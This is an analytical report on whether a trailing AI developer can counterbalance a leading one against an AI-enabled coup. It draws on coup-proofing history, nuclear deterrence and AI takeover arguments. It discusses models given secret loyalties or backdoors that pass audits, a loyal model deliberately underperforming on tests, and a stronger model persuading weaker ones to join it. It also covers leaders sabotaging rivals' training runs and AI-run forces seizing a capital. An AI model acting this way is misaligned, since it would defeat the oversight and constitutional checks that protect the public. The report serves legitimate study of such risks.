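# Whether a trailing AI developer can serve as a credible counterweight to the leader

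## What it means for one AI supplier to check another

Armed forces and government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) from a small number of private companies. These developers build models, which are software trained on large amounts of data to write, plan, program or steer machines. The state uses the models for intelligence, logistics, network defence or weapons. This report calls the developer with the most capable system at any given time the leader, and any developer behind it a follower or trailing developer.

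If a government relies on a single AI developer, whoever controls the model may be able to turn it against that government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends buying from several independent developers as a safeguard. Governments also have more mundane reasons to use several suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes an order to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors as part of a drive to adopt AI faster, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that no military commander would accept a weapon system or communications network with a single point of failure.

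However, the safeguard protects against a seizure of power only if the second developer is capable enough to affect the outcome. How capable it must be depends on its role, and the oldest precedents for that role come from states that kept two armies.

### Why rulers keep a second army

In a coup, a small group takes over a critical part of the state apparatus and uses it to push the government out of the rest. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) takes this definition from the strategist Edward Luttwak. It explains why coups can succeed with so few troops. The plotters only need most of the army to stand aside for a day or two and do not have to defeat all of it.

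Counterbalancing means keeping separate armed forces that can block one another from seizing power. Ülgül and Demir, writing about Turkey, describe civilian leaders who set up border guards, secret police and bodyguard units under their own chains of command. Each of these bodies is a counterweight, a separate force that can resist, expose or replace another. In the AI case, the counterweight is a separate supplier, and the aim is likewise that no supplier can seize power alone.

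A second armed force can block a coup by refusing to join. The plotters then control only part of the state's armed power, so they no longer look certain to succeed, an impression coups often depend on. The second force can also fight the plotters. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts fail mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for the forces to coordinate.

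In Quinlivan's account, the second force can be smaller and weaker than the regular army and need not be able to win a civil war. It must be large, loyal and close enough to engage disloyal troops near the few places that a coup has to capture. In the 1970s, for example, Saudi planners sent the regular army to bases along the borders and placed large National Guard garrisons between those bases and the capital. Quinlivan adds that the second force should carry the same kind of equipment as regular units, so that plotters count it when they weigh their chances, and that it should report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry.

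*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the problem that a ruler who divides the armed forces risks retaliation from the army.

### From two officer corps to two developers

Soldiers can disobey, and this limits what a ruler can do with an army. Forethought's argument starts with the loss of that check. If AI systems replace soldiers, a would-be ruler no longer has to persuade anyone, and control of the army depends on whose instructions the systems follow. Someone at the developer might train a model to serve one person's hidden interests while it behaves normally in every test, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. A state that ran all its forces on that model would give that person control of its army.

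The AI version of counterbalancing therefore gives different units or agencies systems from different developers. A secret loyalty planted at one company would reach only the units that company supplies. Systems in the other units would lack the hidden instruction, so they would not respond to the plotter.

Buying from several companies does not by itself ensure that one AI supplier can check another. Suppose three contractors build all of a country's military drones, and all three use the same developer's AI to design them. That developer could subvert every drone. Forethought concludes, under the heading "balance of production", that several AI developers must supply the systems that design military AI as well as the systems that pilot it. Shared software is a related weakness, because one flaw may expose most of a country's forces to the same attack.

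A second developer does nothing to stop a coup by a head of state who has legal authority over both the army and the guard, if both sets of AI systems obey. Forethought treats this as a separate problem, to be solved by dividing command so that no one person directs enough AI forces to seize power. The analogy with the Middle Eastern cases is imperfect here because the rulers Quinlivan studied built second forces to protect themselves, whereas the AI proposal is supposed to protect a constitution, if necessary from the ruler.

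*War Claude*, a forum post of March 2026, suggests that the US military use several AIs, at least one of them developed inside the military, with no single system close to controlling half of the forces. A reader replied that the weaker models would be the weak spots in the whole military, and that the most capable one could probably talk the others into joining it. Neither offers evidence, but the reply identifies the difficulty with the proposal, which is that a limit on each system's share of the forces does not account for differences in ability.

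### An army on one system, a guard on another

A hypothetical state has an army and a national guard. The army uses models from developer A, the leader, and the guard uses models from developer B, which is some months behind. In both forces the models fly drones, drive vehicles, route supplies and defend networks, and neither force has enough troops left to manage without them. The army's bases lie along the frontier and the guard's lie between the frontier and the capital, as in Saudi Arabia. The two forces answer to different ministries, and B's engineers built the guard's systems without using A's models.

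Now suppose that A's chief executive has planted a secret loyalty in the army's systems and one night uses it to send columns of uncrewed vehicles to the capital. The guard runs on B, and whether that matters may depend on how many months B is behind A, so that lag is the only thing to vary in this scenario.

### Four jobs, and how good B must be at each

Some tasks the guard might use B's models for require a fixed level of ability. Translating an intercepted message is one, because further progress at A does not make the message harder to translate. In other tasks, success depends only on ability relative to the opponent's. The standard example is breaking into a network that an opponent is defending.

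Let *a* be the leader's ability and *b* the follower's. In a fixed-level task, the follower succeeds once *b* reaches a threshold that does not change when *a* rises. In a relative contest, the odds depend on the difference *a* − *b*, so the follower can improve every month and still lose ground. A follower with a steady lag will eventually pass every fixed threshold that the leader passes, but it may never catch up in a contest.

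The most demanding job is to **resist** in a direct contest. The guard must stop or delay the columns while keeping A's models out of its own networks. Forethought regards hacking as a route to a coup in its own right, since an attacker with far stronger cyber capabilities could disable some military systems and take over others. B's models might be better than any human hacker and still fail here if A's models are better than B's. Position and numbers make the guard's task somewhat easier, since it has to hold only a few critical points and does not have to retake the frontier.

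A counterweight may instead **detect and expose** a plot before anyone acts on it. Rulers have long used security services this way. Quinlivan describes agencies with overlapping duties that watch the army and one another, each with its own line to the leadership. In the hypothetical, the guard's analysts would use B's models to read the army's logs and to examine A's model for hidden aims. Flagging an undisguised order to surround the legislature takes a fixed level of ability, which a fairly modest model can have. Finding a secret loyalty that A's best systems have worked to conceal depends on how well B's models can search compared with how well A's can hide. Forethought expects developers at similar levels to be able to monitor each other's systems, and says that this becomes impossible when one project has a large lead. An auditor can also fail because it lacks access to the model's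 internals or its training data, a problem that improving B's models would not solve. The analysts also need someone to report to, or detection won't help.

The state may also need to **replace** a supplier that has withdrawn or that it no longer trusts. In 2026, Anthropic, a US developer, and the Pentagon could not agree on the terms for military use of Anthropic's models. As Fortune (2026) recounted, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and had to look for other suppliers. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) has since directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy it sets out. The threat of ending a contract has little force unless another supplier can do the work.

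To replace A's model, B's model mostly needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If it can route the army's supplies, the army can keep eating, even if A's model would have done the job much better. It also matters whether the substitute is closed or open-weight. A closed model is reachable only through its developer's own service, so the developer can cut off access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone may download, run and modify. Once the state holds a copy, no company can take it back. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models and could fall back on them if every large company refused to supply it. But if A's systems are still running and hostile when the army tries to switch, or if a foreign enemy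 has models as good as A's, the substitute has to compete with those models, and a fixed level of capability may not be enough.

Finally, a counterweight can **deter**. Even if the guard can't defeat the army, it may be able to wreck what the plotters want to own, such as the capital's power supply or A's data centres. The ability this takes depends first on how fragile the target is, so the required level may stay fixed unless A uses its lead to harden the target. In that case, the level rises with A's ability. Deterrence also requires the plotters to know about the threat and believe it. It might work best on people who would take an easy chance at a coup but would never plan one from nothing. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters are of this type. Between states, the same ability to do harm can itself be dangerous. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025)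 warns that a state which sees a rival pulling far ahead in AI might take military action early to prevent the imbalance.

### "Four months behind" and "half as good"

Two common measures of the distance between developers are easily confused. The lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. The score gap is the difference between their scores on a single test or index on the same date.

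The gap between a leading developer, A, and a trailing one, B, can look large or small depending on how it is measured. Suppose we compare their models by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In February, A's model has a time horizon of two hours. In June, A's new model reaches four hours and B's reaches two. B is then four months behind, and its time horizon is half as long as A's. But on an easy exam that both models have nearly mastered, A might score 96 and B 94 on the same day, and a buyer who saw only those scores would call them equals.

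If progress then speeds up so that A's time horizon doubles every month after June, it reaches 64 hours by October. B, still exactly four months behind, has reached 4 hours, so it has fallen from half of A's level to a sixteenth. In general, the score gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of progress over those months, which is why Forethought warns that a delay of months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI accelerates its own development.

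For fixed-level jobs, the lag is more useful, because it is how long the state must wait before B can do what A does today. For contests, the gap matters more, although the state can't tell from either figure who would win. A thirty-point gap on a test may decide whether a network intrusion succeeds or make no difference.

Comparisons of released models can also understate the gap between developers. When Forethought wrote in 2025, developers were already using models internally for months before releasing them. If A's chief executive is one of the few people who can use the most capable AI, an unreleased model, the guard faces that model's abilities rather than those of the version the army bought.

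Opinions differ on how far a trailing developer can fall behind and still check the leader. Some hold that only a near-equal can do so, because even a modest lead can decide contests of hacking, concealment and persuasion. Others hold that a clearly weaker rival can still be a check, because blocking, exposing or damaging a seizure of power takes less ability than carrying one out. On a third view, which developer is ahead matters less, and the outcome depends mainly on how much computing power each side has and how many copies and machines it can run.

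## The case that only near-equals count

On the strictest view, B is no check on A if its models lose whenever they compete with A's, because the jobs that decide a coup are contests. The guard must find any loyalty hidden in A's models and keep those models out of its own systems. B may still translate intercepts and route supplies as well as the guard will ever need, and someone who holds this view can agree that the state should have a spare supplier for peacetime. They deny only that B would stop A's chief executive.

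### How a lead becomes control of the forces

Forethought argues that if everyone could use AI that excels at hacking, strategy and weapons design, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because its opponents would have the same help. A takeover becomes easier when a few people have much stronger capabilities than everyone else, which Forethought calls exclusive access.

The leader could be left without near-equals if the number of leading developers falls. Forethought cites a forecast that the most expensive training run would cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027, which few organisations can afford. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of science questions. A government worried about spies or terrorists might also merge the remaining projects into one, which could then stay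 years ahead of any other project.

Access can also narrow inside a single company. Developers will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities from customers for safety reasons, and a chief executive could demand an exemption from the restrictions on staff. Once AI systems do the research, few human researchers may remain to notice how good the newest model is. Forethought adds that a model loyal to the executive could deliberately underperform on tests, so outsiders might not know a gap existed.

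The state's dependence on the leader then follows from ordinary purchasing, without any plot. Forethought thinks that a leading project with much stronger models could become the main source of AI for designing military systems, because a contractor that refuses to use them will lose to one that uses them. In one of its scenarios, a government has several AI providers, but most of its personnel use the best one. The hypothetical guard avoids this dependence only because B's engineers work without A's models, which puts them at a greater disadvantage as A's lead grows.

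Shared software becomes a more serious weakness once A's models have designed most of the equipment. Forethought thinks that models from one project, working in a hurry, may reuse the same techniques and code across most of what they design. A person with exclusive access to the best hacking model would be well placed to find the common flaws. They would not need to control every system, because small forces have carried out coups before. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

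A large enough lead might even let a plotter bypass the existing forces. Forethought expects that AI from one project could eventually contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Automated factories could then build the weapons without human workers who might report it. The army and the guard would be unprepared for this new force when it appeared in the capital, and B's share of the contracts would make no difference.

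### Auditing a stronger developer

Even if B can't beat A's models in a fight, the state could ask B to inspect them before they go into service. Forethought doubts this would work if B were well behind.

In 2025 Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system took so much technical work that colleagues would very probably notice. But more advanced models could hide an aim more subtly, and AI systems could do the planting without involving colleagues who might notice. Forethought expects detection to improve too, and it doesn't claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one. It worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, as B's analysts would when searching A's models for a hidden loyalty.

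The loyalty may also enter the system long before any military buyer looks at it. A chief executive could first have the company's internal research models trained to be loyal. Those models would build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, and a later generation would go to the army. The guard's analysts would then be testing a system that earlier models had designed to pass their tests.

Forethought illustrates this with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a merged US government project. No outside organisation can find the backdoors he orders, because the project's abilities have overtaken everyone else's, and his combat robots eventually surround the White House. The story isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is, but it shows why the state would be unable to check the leader's models, since only the leader would have the expertise to examine them.

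### Decisive strategic advantage

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion about the whole world. It concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book on superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts one month and the leader is four months ahead, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If it lasts ten years, the two go through nearly all of it at the same time. According to a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), a head start of months may be enough for the first superintelligent system to deal with every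 potential competitor.

Critics answered that the takeoff would be slow. Other projects would always be only slightly behind, and coalitions of them would hold the leader back, much as the guard is supposed to hold back the army. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, granted the slow takeoff and argued for Bostrom's conclusion anyway. With its premises made explicit, the argument runs:

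1. AI will bring change like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.
2. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the rest of the world.
3. If progress runs *k* times faster, the lead needed for conquest shrinks to 30/*k* years. That is 3 years at ten times the speed, and 0.3 years, or just under four months, at a hundred times.
4. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and an AI developer that hoards its discoveries could keep one for several years.
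5. Therefore there is a reasonable chance that one project will be able to dominate the world.

Kokotajlo put that chance at 30% or more. He supports the claim about a 30-year lead mostly with military history. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also uses chess Elo ratings, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He says he is no historian, and these are impressions rather than measurements.

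On hoarding, he points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but technology leaks more from an entire economy than from a single company.

Kokotajlo also thinks developers would find it harder to pool AI research than countries find it to run an embargo, because research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a coalition that did succeed would just be another project with a decisive advantage. This second point may save his conclusion, but it gives less support to the view that only near-equals count, because a state that fears one executive would be glad to see a broad coalition in the lead.

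Kokotajlo's worked example also overstates the value of a six-month lead. A leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks and spying cut its lead to six months, which he values at 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to reach the 30-year mark, progress would have to run at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

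Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the number of ideas only the leader has with the time a follower needs to catch up. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which help the follower just as much, its lead in time shrinks as the pace rises. He therefore withdrew the claim that a leader could easily keep its lead through the takeoff. He still held that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common and that one would probably be enough if it lasted.

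The correction weakens the case less if contests depend on the gap in ideas rather than the gap in months. A commenter on the *Review* asked whether ideas were the better measure, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". He compared the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they accelerate. Similarly, the gap in ability between A and B can grow while B's lag in months stays the same.

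A coup in one country also requires much less than world domination. In the *Review*, Kokotajlo quotes Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual change he had adopted, as accepting that a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, but doubting that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined a company taking over the US government from inside, never fighting it. The company would use lobbying and activism helped by better technology, usually after its own AI systems had taken control of it. This is closer to the case of a chief executive whose models already run the army.

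### A guard that A can capture

So far a weak B has only been useless. It could also do harm, if A can turn B's systems against the state.

Forethought suggests that a leading project could use its hacking ability to sabotage a trailing project's training runs and, with enough ability, might make the trailing project's models secretly loyal to the leader. It calls such attacks risky. They are more likely where the government supports them or where the attacker's AI is good enough to leave no trace. If A's chief executive managed it, the guard would be running models that carried B's name but were loyal to A, and it would let the columns pass its garrisons. The reader of *War Claude* who expected the most capable model to talk the others into joining it had a similar outcome in mind, though here B's models wouldn't need to be persuaded.

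This doesn't mean the state would have done better with A alone. If A had been the only supplier, its chief executive would have controlled both forces from the start, and capturing B only puts him back in that position. At worst, a weak guard fails to stop him.

Adding a weaker supplier does harm by giving other attackers an easier way in. A foreign intelligence service or a faction in the interior ministry might be able to break into B's systems but not A's. It would then control garrisons that the state deliberately placed near the capital, and the cases of Dahomey and Ghana show how few troops a coup may need.

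A weak guard can also give false reassurance. A government that trusts the guard to stop the army may automate the army faster, or leave fewer people in charge of the off-switches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state's other precautions would stop half of all plots, but that after hiring B the state relaxes them until they stop only 30%. A plot then succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of the remaining plots that the guard stops. If the guard stops a tenth of them, the plotters' chance of success rises from 50% to 63%. The guard has to stop about 29% to bring that chance back to 50%. The harm disappears if the state keeps its other precautions as they were, but a finance ministry that has just paid for a second supplier may be reluctant to keep funding them in full.

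### Claude Mythos and the power to choose who is protected

In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic limited access to its own staff and a small set of customers. It later gave access for defensive work to the partners in the Project Glasswing programme, including Apple, Google, JP Morgan Chase and Amazon's cloud business.

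To those who think only near-equals count, this was a mild case of the exclusive access that had previously only been forecast. Until rivals caught up, one private company decided who could use the strongest hacking tool and who could prepare against it, and no public rule governed its choice. Such a model also reduces the number of skilled people needed for a plot against the state. The plotters wouldn't have to overpower the state if they could cause a few failures in communications or payments at the right moment and keep other forces from intervening while they acted.

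Glasswing can also support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic let defenders use its best model before attackers had an equivalent. This resembles Forethought's advice to use powerful cyber capabilities to secure AI developers, the military and their overseers first, and to share them more widely afterwards. A guard with access to A's model could use it to patch its own networks, which would make B's lag matter less.

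That arrangement might protect the guard from a foreign attacker, but it is a poor defence against A. A would decide whether the guard was on the list. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal system could help its principal fully while underperforming for everyone else, or give opponents misleading advice. The guard would be relying on A's model to find the holes that A's chief executive meant to use. To check that model's work, the guard would need another model about as good, which again raises the question of whether B's is good enough.

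### How large a gap each step needs

The view that only near-equals count is stronger than anything Forethought asserts. Forethought's claims about monitoring cover only developers at similar levels and a project with a large lead. Many real followers will fall between those cases, and the claim that they don't count is an assumption. Forethought mostly describes the dangerous lead in words such as "much stronger", but one footnote converts a lead of months into a gap in ability. It gives a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would resemble the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This estimate depends on a disputed forecast about automated research and is of little use for judging a four-month lead at today's pace.

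Dominating the world or building a secret army clearly requires an enormous lead. Hacking many different military systems at once probably does too, and Forethought concedes that such a hack may seem implausible. But if the systems share a flaw, as when every drone runs the same faulty software, an attacker with a modest lead, or with no lead but some luck, could take control of them all. The state can reduce that danger by using varied designs, whatever B's rank.

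The claim about purchasing requires the smallest gap between A and B. If prices are similar, contractors may choose A because it is slightly better, and a government can drift into dependence on A while B is still close behind. This is perhaps the most secure step in the whole argument, but a small lead produces dependence only if the government buys as a private firm would. The state could instead reserve the guard's design work for B and accept somewhat worse equipment.

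It is less clear whether detecting a hidden loyalty requires a near-equal. A weaker auditor is at a disadvantage, but Forethought doesn't show how quickly the chance of detection drops as the auditor falls further behind. Access may matter as much as capability. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the history of changes to it, because planting a loyalty may require particular techniques that are much easier to spot in those records. An auditor some months behind who has all of them might do better than an equal who sees only the finished model.

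Capturing B's models by planting a loyalty during training, without B noticing, seems to require a large lead. Breaking into some of the guard's systems after deployment might require a smaller one, especially if B's engineers have left old flaws unpatched.

Some routes to a coup don't require one developer to be ahead of another. Forethought says the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project but remains serious when several companies are similarly capable. If the AI systems in both the army and the guard already obey the head of state, he or she doesn't need a better model than anyone else's. B's chief executive could plant a loyalty in the guard's systems, just as A's could in the army's, and the guard would be more dangerous under that executive's control if B had caught up with A. Parity between companies also doesn't help much if a few people inside each one keep the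 best model to themselves. Forethought therefore also wants developers to give trusted outsiders, including auditors and members of the legislature, the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives.

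## The case that a weaker rival can still check the leader

People who think a weaker rival can check the leader start from the idea that stopping a seizure of power is easier than carrying one out. The leading developer's chief executive would have to take the capital and then hold it, while the forces defending it would succeed if the attempt failed for any reason.

The evidence for this view comes from coups against ordinary armies, nuclear deterrence and computer security. Almost none of it concerns a contest between two AI-run forces, so any of these arguments might not apply to one.

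### One brigade in Baghdad

Arab states went through 55 attempted coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan published his study in 1999. He used histories and lists of military units, but no statistical test, to compare how these two regimes and the Saudi monarchy protected themselves.

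In Iraq, the Republican Guard served as a counterweight to the army, though for years it was far weaker. After seizing power in 1968, the Baath party purged the officer corps and restaffed the Guard, then a small force in the capital, with party members and men from Saddam's home town of Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Guard was still only an oversized brigade of mechanised infantry, with a few thousand soldiers. The leadership kept it out of the invasion at first and sent it to the front only after the army had failed to clear the city of Khorramshahr. Even then, the leadership ordered one unit back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

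Quinlivan argues that a small loyal guard can restrain a large army partly because the regular officers' training leads them to plan a coup as they would any other operation. They assume they may have to defeat the guard, so they want several times its strength on their side, and every extra unit brings more people into the plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conspirator has a 5% chance of giving the plot away. With ten conspirators the chance of exposure is 40%, and with thirty it is 79%. Much of the protection a loyal brigade provides can therefore come before any fighting, because it forces plotters to recruit people they can't be sure of.

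A counterweight can still be too weak to matter. The Baath party also had a mass militia, the Popular Army, which may have reached 650,000 people during the war with Iran. It was poorly trained, had few supporting weapons, and often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. Officers planning a coup would probably have disregarded it.

It is hard to say how much the Guard contributed to the regime's survival. Saddam also purged officers, ran several overlapping security agencies and paid supporters with oil revenue. In June 1973, with the Guard already in place, a plot by the party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, almost succeeded. Kzar was poorly organised and had little political support, but he was the regime's only security chief.

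In Syria the forces did confront each other. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which Asad had created to guard against coups. Its four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, and it had first claim on the newest tanks. Asad reportedly brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce Syria's Republican Guard. The stand-off lasted about a month, until Rifaat met his brother and accepted Asad's authority.

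Quinlivan uses this episode to illustrate how parallel forces can prevent a rapid seizure of power. Without either side having to win a battle, the blocking force held long enough for other pressures to build, including a reported order from religious leaders for their followers to quit the Defense Companies. The episode is also a warning to a state that hires B, because Rifaat's force had begun as the counterweight.

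### Failed coups and attempted coups

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show whether regimes with similar guards fell. De Bruin makes the same criticism of many earlier studies in *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about her book on coup prevention. She compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. She used details of each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment to identify those that could act as counterweights. She then examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve that failed and four that succeeded.

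De Bruin found that a coup is less likely to succeed against a ruler who has counterweights, but she found no association between counterbalancing and fewer attempts. She also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. A second force seems to help defeat a plot already in motion but do little to stop people from plotting.

The members of that second force resist a coup because they expect to lose their position if the plotters win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes this as a commitment problem. A new regime has a reason to disband the force, because the ousted ruler might use it to stage a rebellion, and the force's members know that.

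De Bruin found only a weak correlation between the strength of a country's military and the success of coups. This fits the idea that plotters fail when somebody resists, even if the army behind them is powerful. The finding doesn't establish how strong a counterweight must be, because it concerns the army's strength alone and not how the two forces compare.

*Coup proofing latent concept and measurement* compares *Preventing Coups d'état* with several other studies that reached different results. Powell (2012) found no significant relationship between the number of effective ground combat organisations in a country and either coup attempts or their outcomes, but he did find that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts and that fewer of those attempts succeeded. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that coup risk starts to rise beyond the point where a country has two equally strong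 military organisations. If risk is lowest at that point, their result supports the view that only a near-equal rival can act as a counterweight.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data from 1950 to 2013 on the Middle East and North Africa, the region of Quinlivan's cases. It concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing lengthens rulers' time in office, but the general risk of a coup remains high. In a review of De Bruin's book, Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would also like to see how the book's result on coup success changes under other measures of counterbalancing. The claim that a second force makes a coup attempt more likely to fail therefore has good support from one large dataset, but it isn't settled.

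A state that creates a second force also takes on some risk of a coup attempt. Attempts increase after new forces are created, but this may be because rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create them, and De Bruin concedes that her data can't rule this out. The type of force also seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge reports that new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

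If the increase is real, A's chief executive might respond as a resentful general would. Once the state announces that B will supply the guard, a plotter has a reason to act before the new systems arrive. B will also probably be least useful then, because its engineers will still be learning how the guard works.

De Bruin also found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. She compares a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with one in 1965 that led to civil war. A guard that can delay A's columns but can't defeat them might turn a one-night coup into a long fight in the capital.

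### An army that does not hesitate

The main objection to applying these findings to AI is that they all concern human soldiers. Quinlivan's account of the Iraqi brigade depends on plotters having to recruit one another. A's chief executive could add a thousand vehicles to the plot without telling anyone new, so the guard would no longer make a leak more likely.

A large loyal force also used to require a large loyal population to recruit from. Quinlivan calculates that a group needs more than 70,000 people to fill a 10,000-man division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. When the Republican Guard grew to 28 brigades late in the war with Iran, it had to recruit well beyond Tikrit. By contrast, a developer can copy one disloyal model into every machine it supplies.

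The guard would also have less effect on bystanders. In a human army, a unit that shoots back can sway officers who have not yet chosen a side. Those officers have careers to protect, and some of Rifaat's men reportedly went home because a religious leader told them to. Neither kind of pressure would work on A's vehicles. The guard would have to stop them physically or break into their software, and the gap between A and B matters for both.

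Automation makes the guard more certain to resist an attack, though the resistance may still fail. Human guards may waver, take a bribe or wait to see who is winning. B's systems would resist whenever they recognised an attack, provided that B had built them properly and nobody had tampered with them.

The earlier research is also limited in scope. De Bruin says her book concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. It does not cover a head of government who seizes more power while in office. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied the Middle East and North Africa, found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it, but the chief executive of a software supplier is neither kind of officer.

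The surviving part of the argument depends on people outside the army. Quinlivan, following Luttwak, argues that a coup succeeds only if the rest of the government and the population quickly accept the new rulers. Replacing soldiers with machines does not replace judges, bank staff, power engineers or foreign governments. As long as a plotter needs some of them, a delay can still be valuable.

The guard only has to hold the capital for longer than the rest of the state needs to cut off the army's systems. If the army's vehicles depend on A's data centres, and officials can disconnect those within six hours, B only has to be good enough for the guard to last six hours. A larger gap between A and B shortens the time the guard can hold out, but B does not need to be A's equal. If the models run on computers inside the vehicles, however, no one can switch them off remotely, and stopping them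 may take so long that a weak guard only delays its defeat.

### A few warheads against thousands

Nuclear strategy offers an example of a weak force deterring a strong one without being able to defeat it. Under minimum deterrence, a state needs only enough nuclear weapons to do unacceptable damage after an enemy has attacked first. In the 1980s France had a few hundred warheads and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands. French planners needed to be able to destroy enough that no Soviet gain from attacking France would be worth the losses, so they did not try to match the Soviet arsenal.

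Suppose a small nuclear power has *N* warheads, a share *s* of them survives the enemy's first strike, and each survivor has a probability *p* of reaching its target. The expected number that arrive is *N* × *s* × *p*. With 300 warheads, a 10% survival rate and a 50% chance of getting through, that is 15. The formula doesn't include the size of the enemy's arsenal, and losing 15 cities is intolerable even for a large power.

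But the enemy's abilities do affect *s* and *p*. Better sensors might find the submarines that carry the warheads, and better defences might intercept the missiles. If a technological lead cuts both to a fifth of their earlier values, the expected number of arriving warheads falls from 15 to 0.6. A small arsenal therefore deters a stronger rival only while that rival can't use its lead to destroy or intercept most of the warheads.

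The threat is also harder to believe when both sides are in the same country. France could threaten Soviet cities because the people harmed would not be French, but a guard that wrecks the capital's power supply harms the people it exists to protect, so A's chief executive might reasonably expect it to hold back. A threat to A's data centres is more believable because it would mainly damage what gives the plotter power.

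### Threatening the data centre

In the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this kind of threat. They argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

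AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and every state's security if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a motive to interfere either way, for example by cyberattack. If the leader expects interference, the threat alone may deter it from starting.

The argument is that a trailing state can restrain the leader by sabotaging its project, which takes less skill than building one. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such sabotage as relatively easy. A leading project needs large data centres, a steady supply of power and long periods of uninterrupted work. A state whose own models are a year behind may still be able to disrupt one of these.

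The analogy with nuclear weapons is weaker in one respect. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and only has to hurt the attacker, while sabotage has to stop the leader before the project succeeds, so the follower must know what the leader is doing. It could miss the danger if the leader spreads its work over many sites or makes most of its progress through better algorithms, which need no new buildings. The two sides would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a bid for dominance. Otherwise the leader might provoke sabotage by accident, or the follower might sabotage an ordinary commercial project.

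The damage may not last, either. If the leader keeps copies of its model elsewhere, losing one data centre might set it back only weeks, and it can use its best models to defend the rest. If the follower relies on a cyberattack to carry out its threat, its success then depends on how capable it is relative to the leader. It could use missiles instead, but an attack on the territory of a nuclear power might start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

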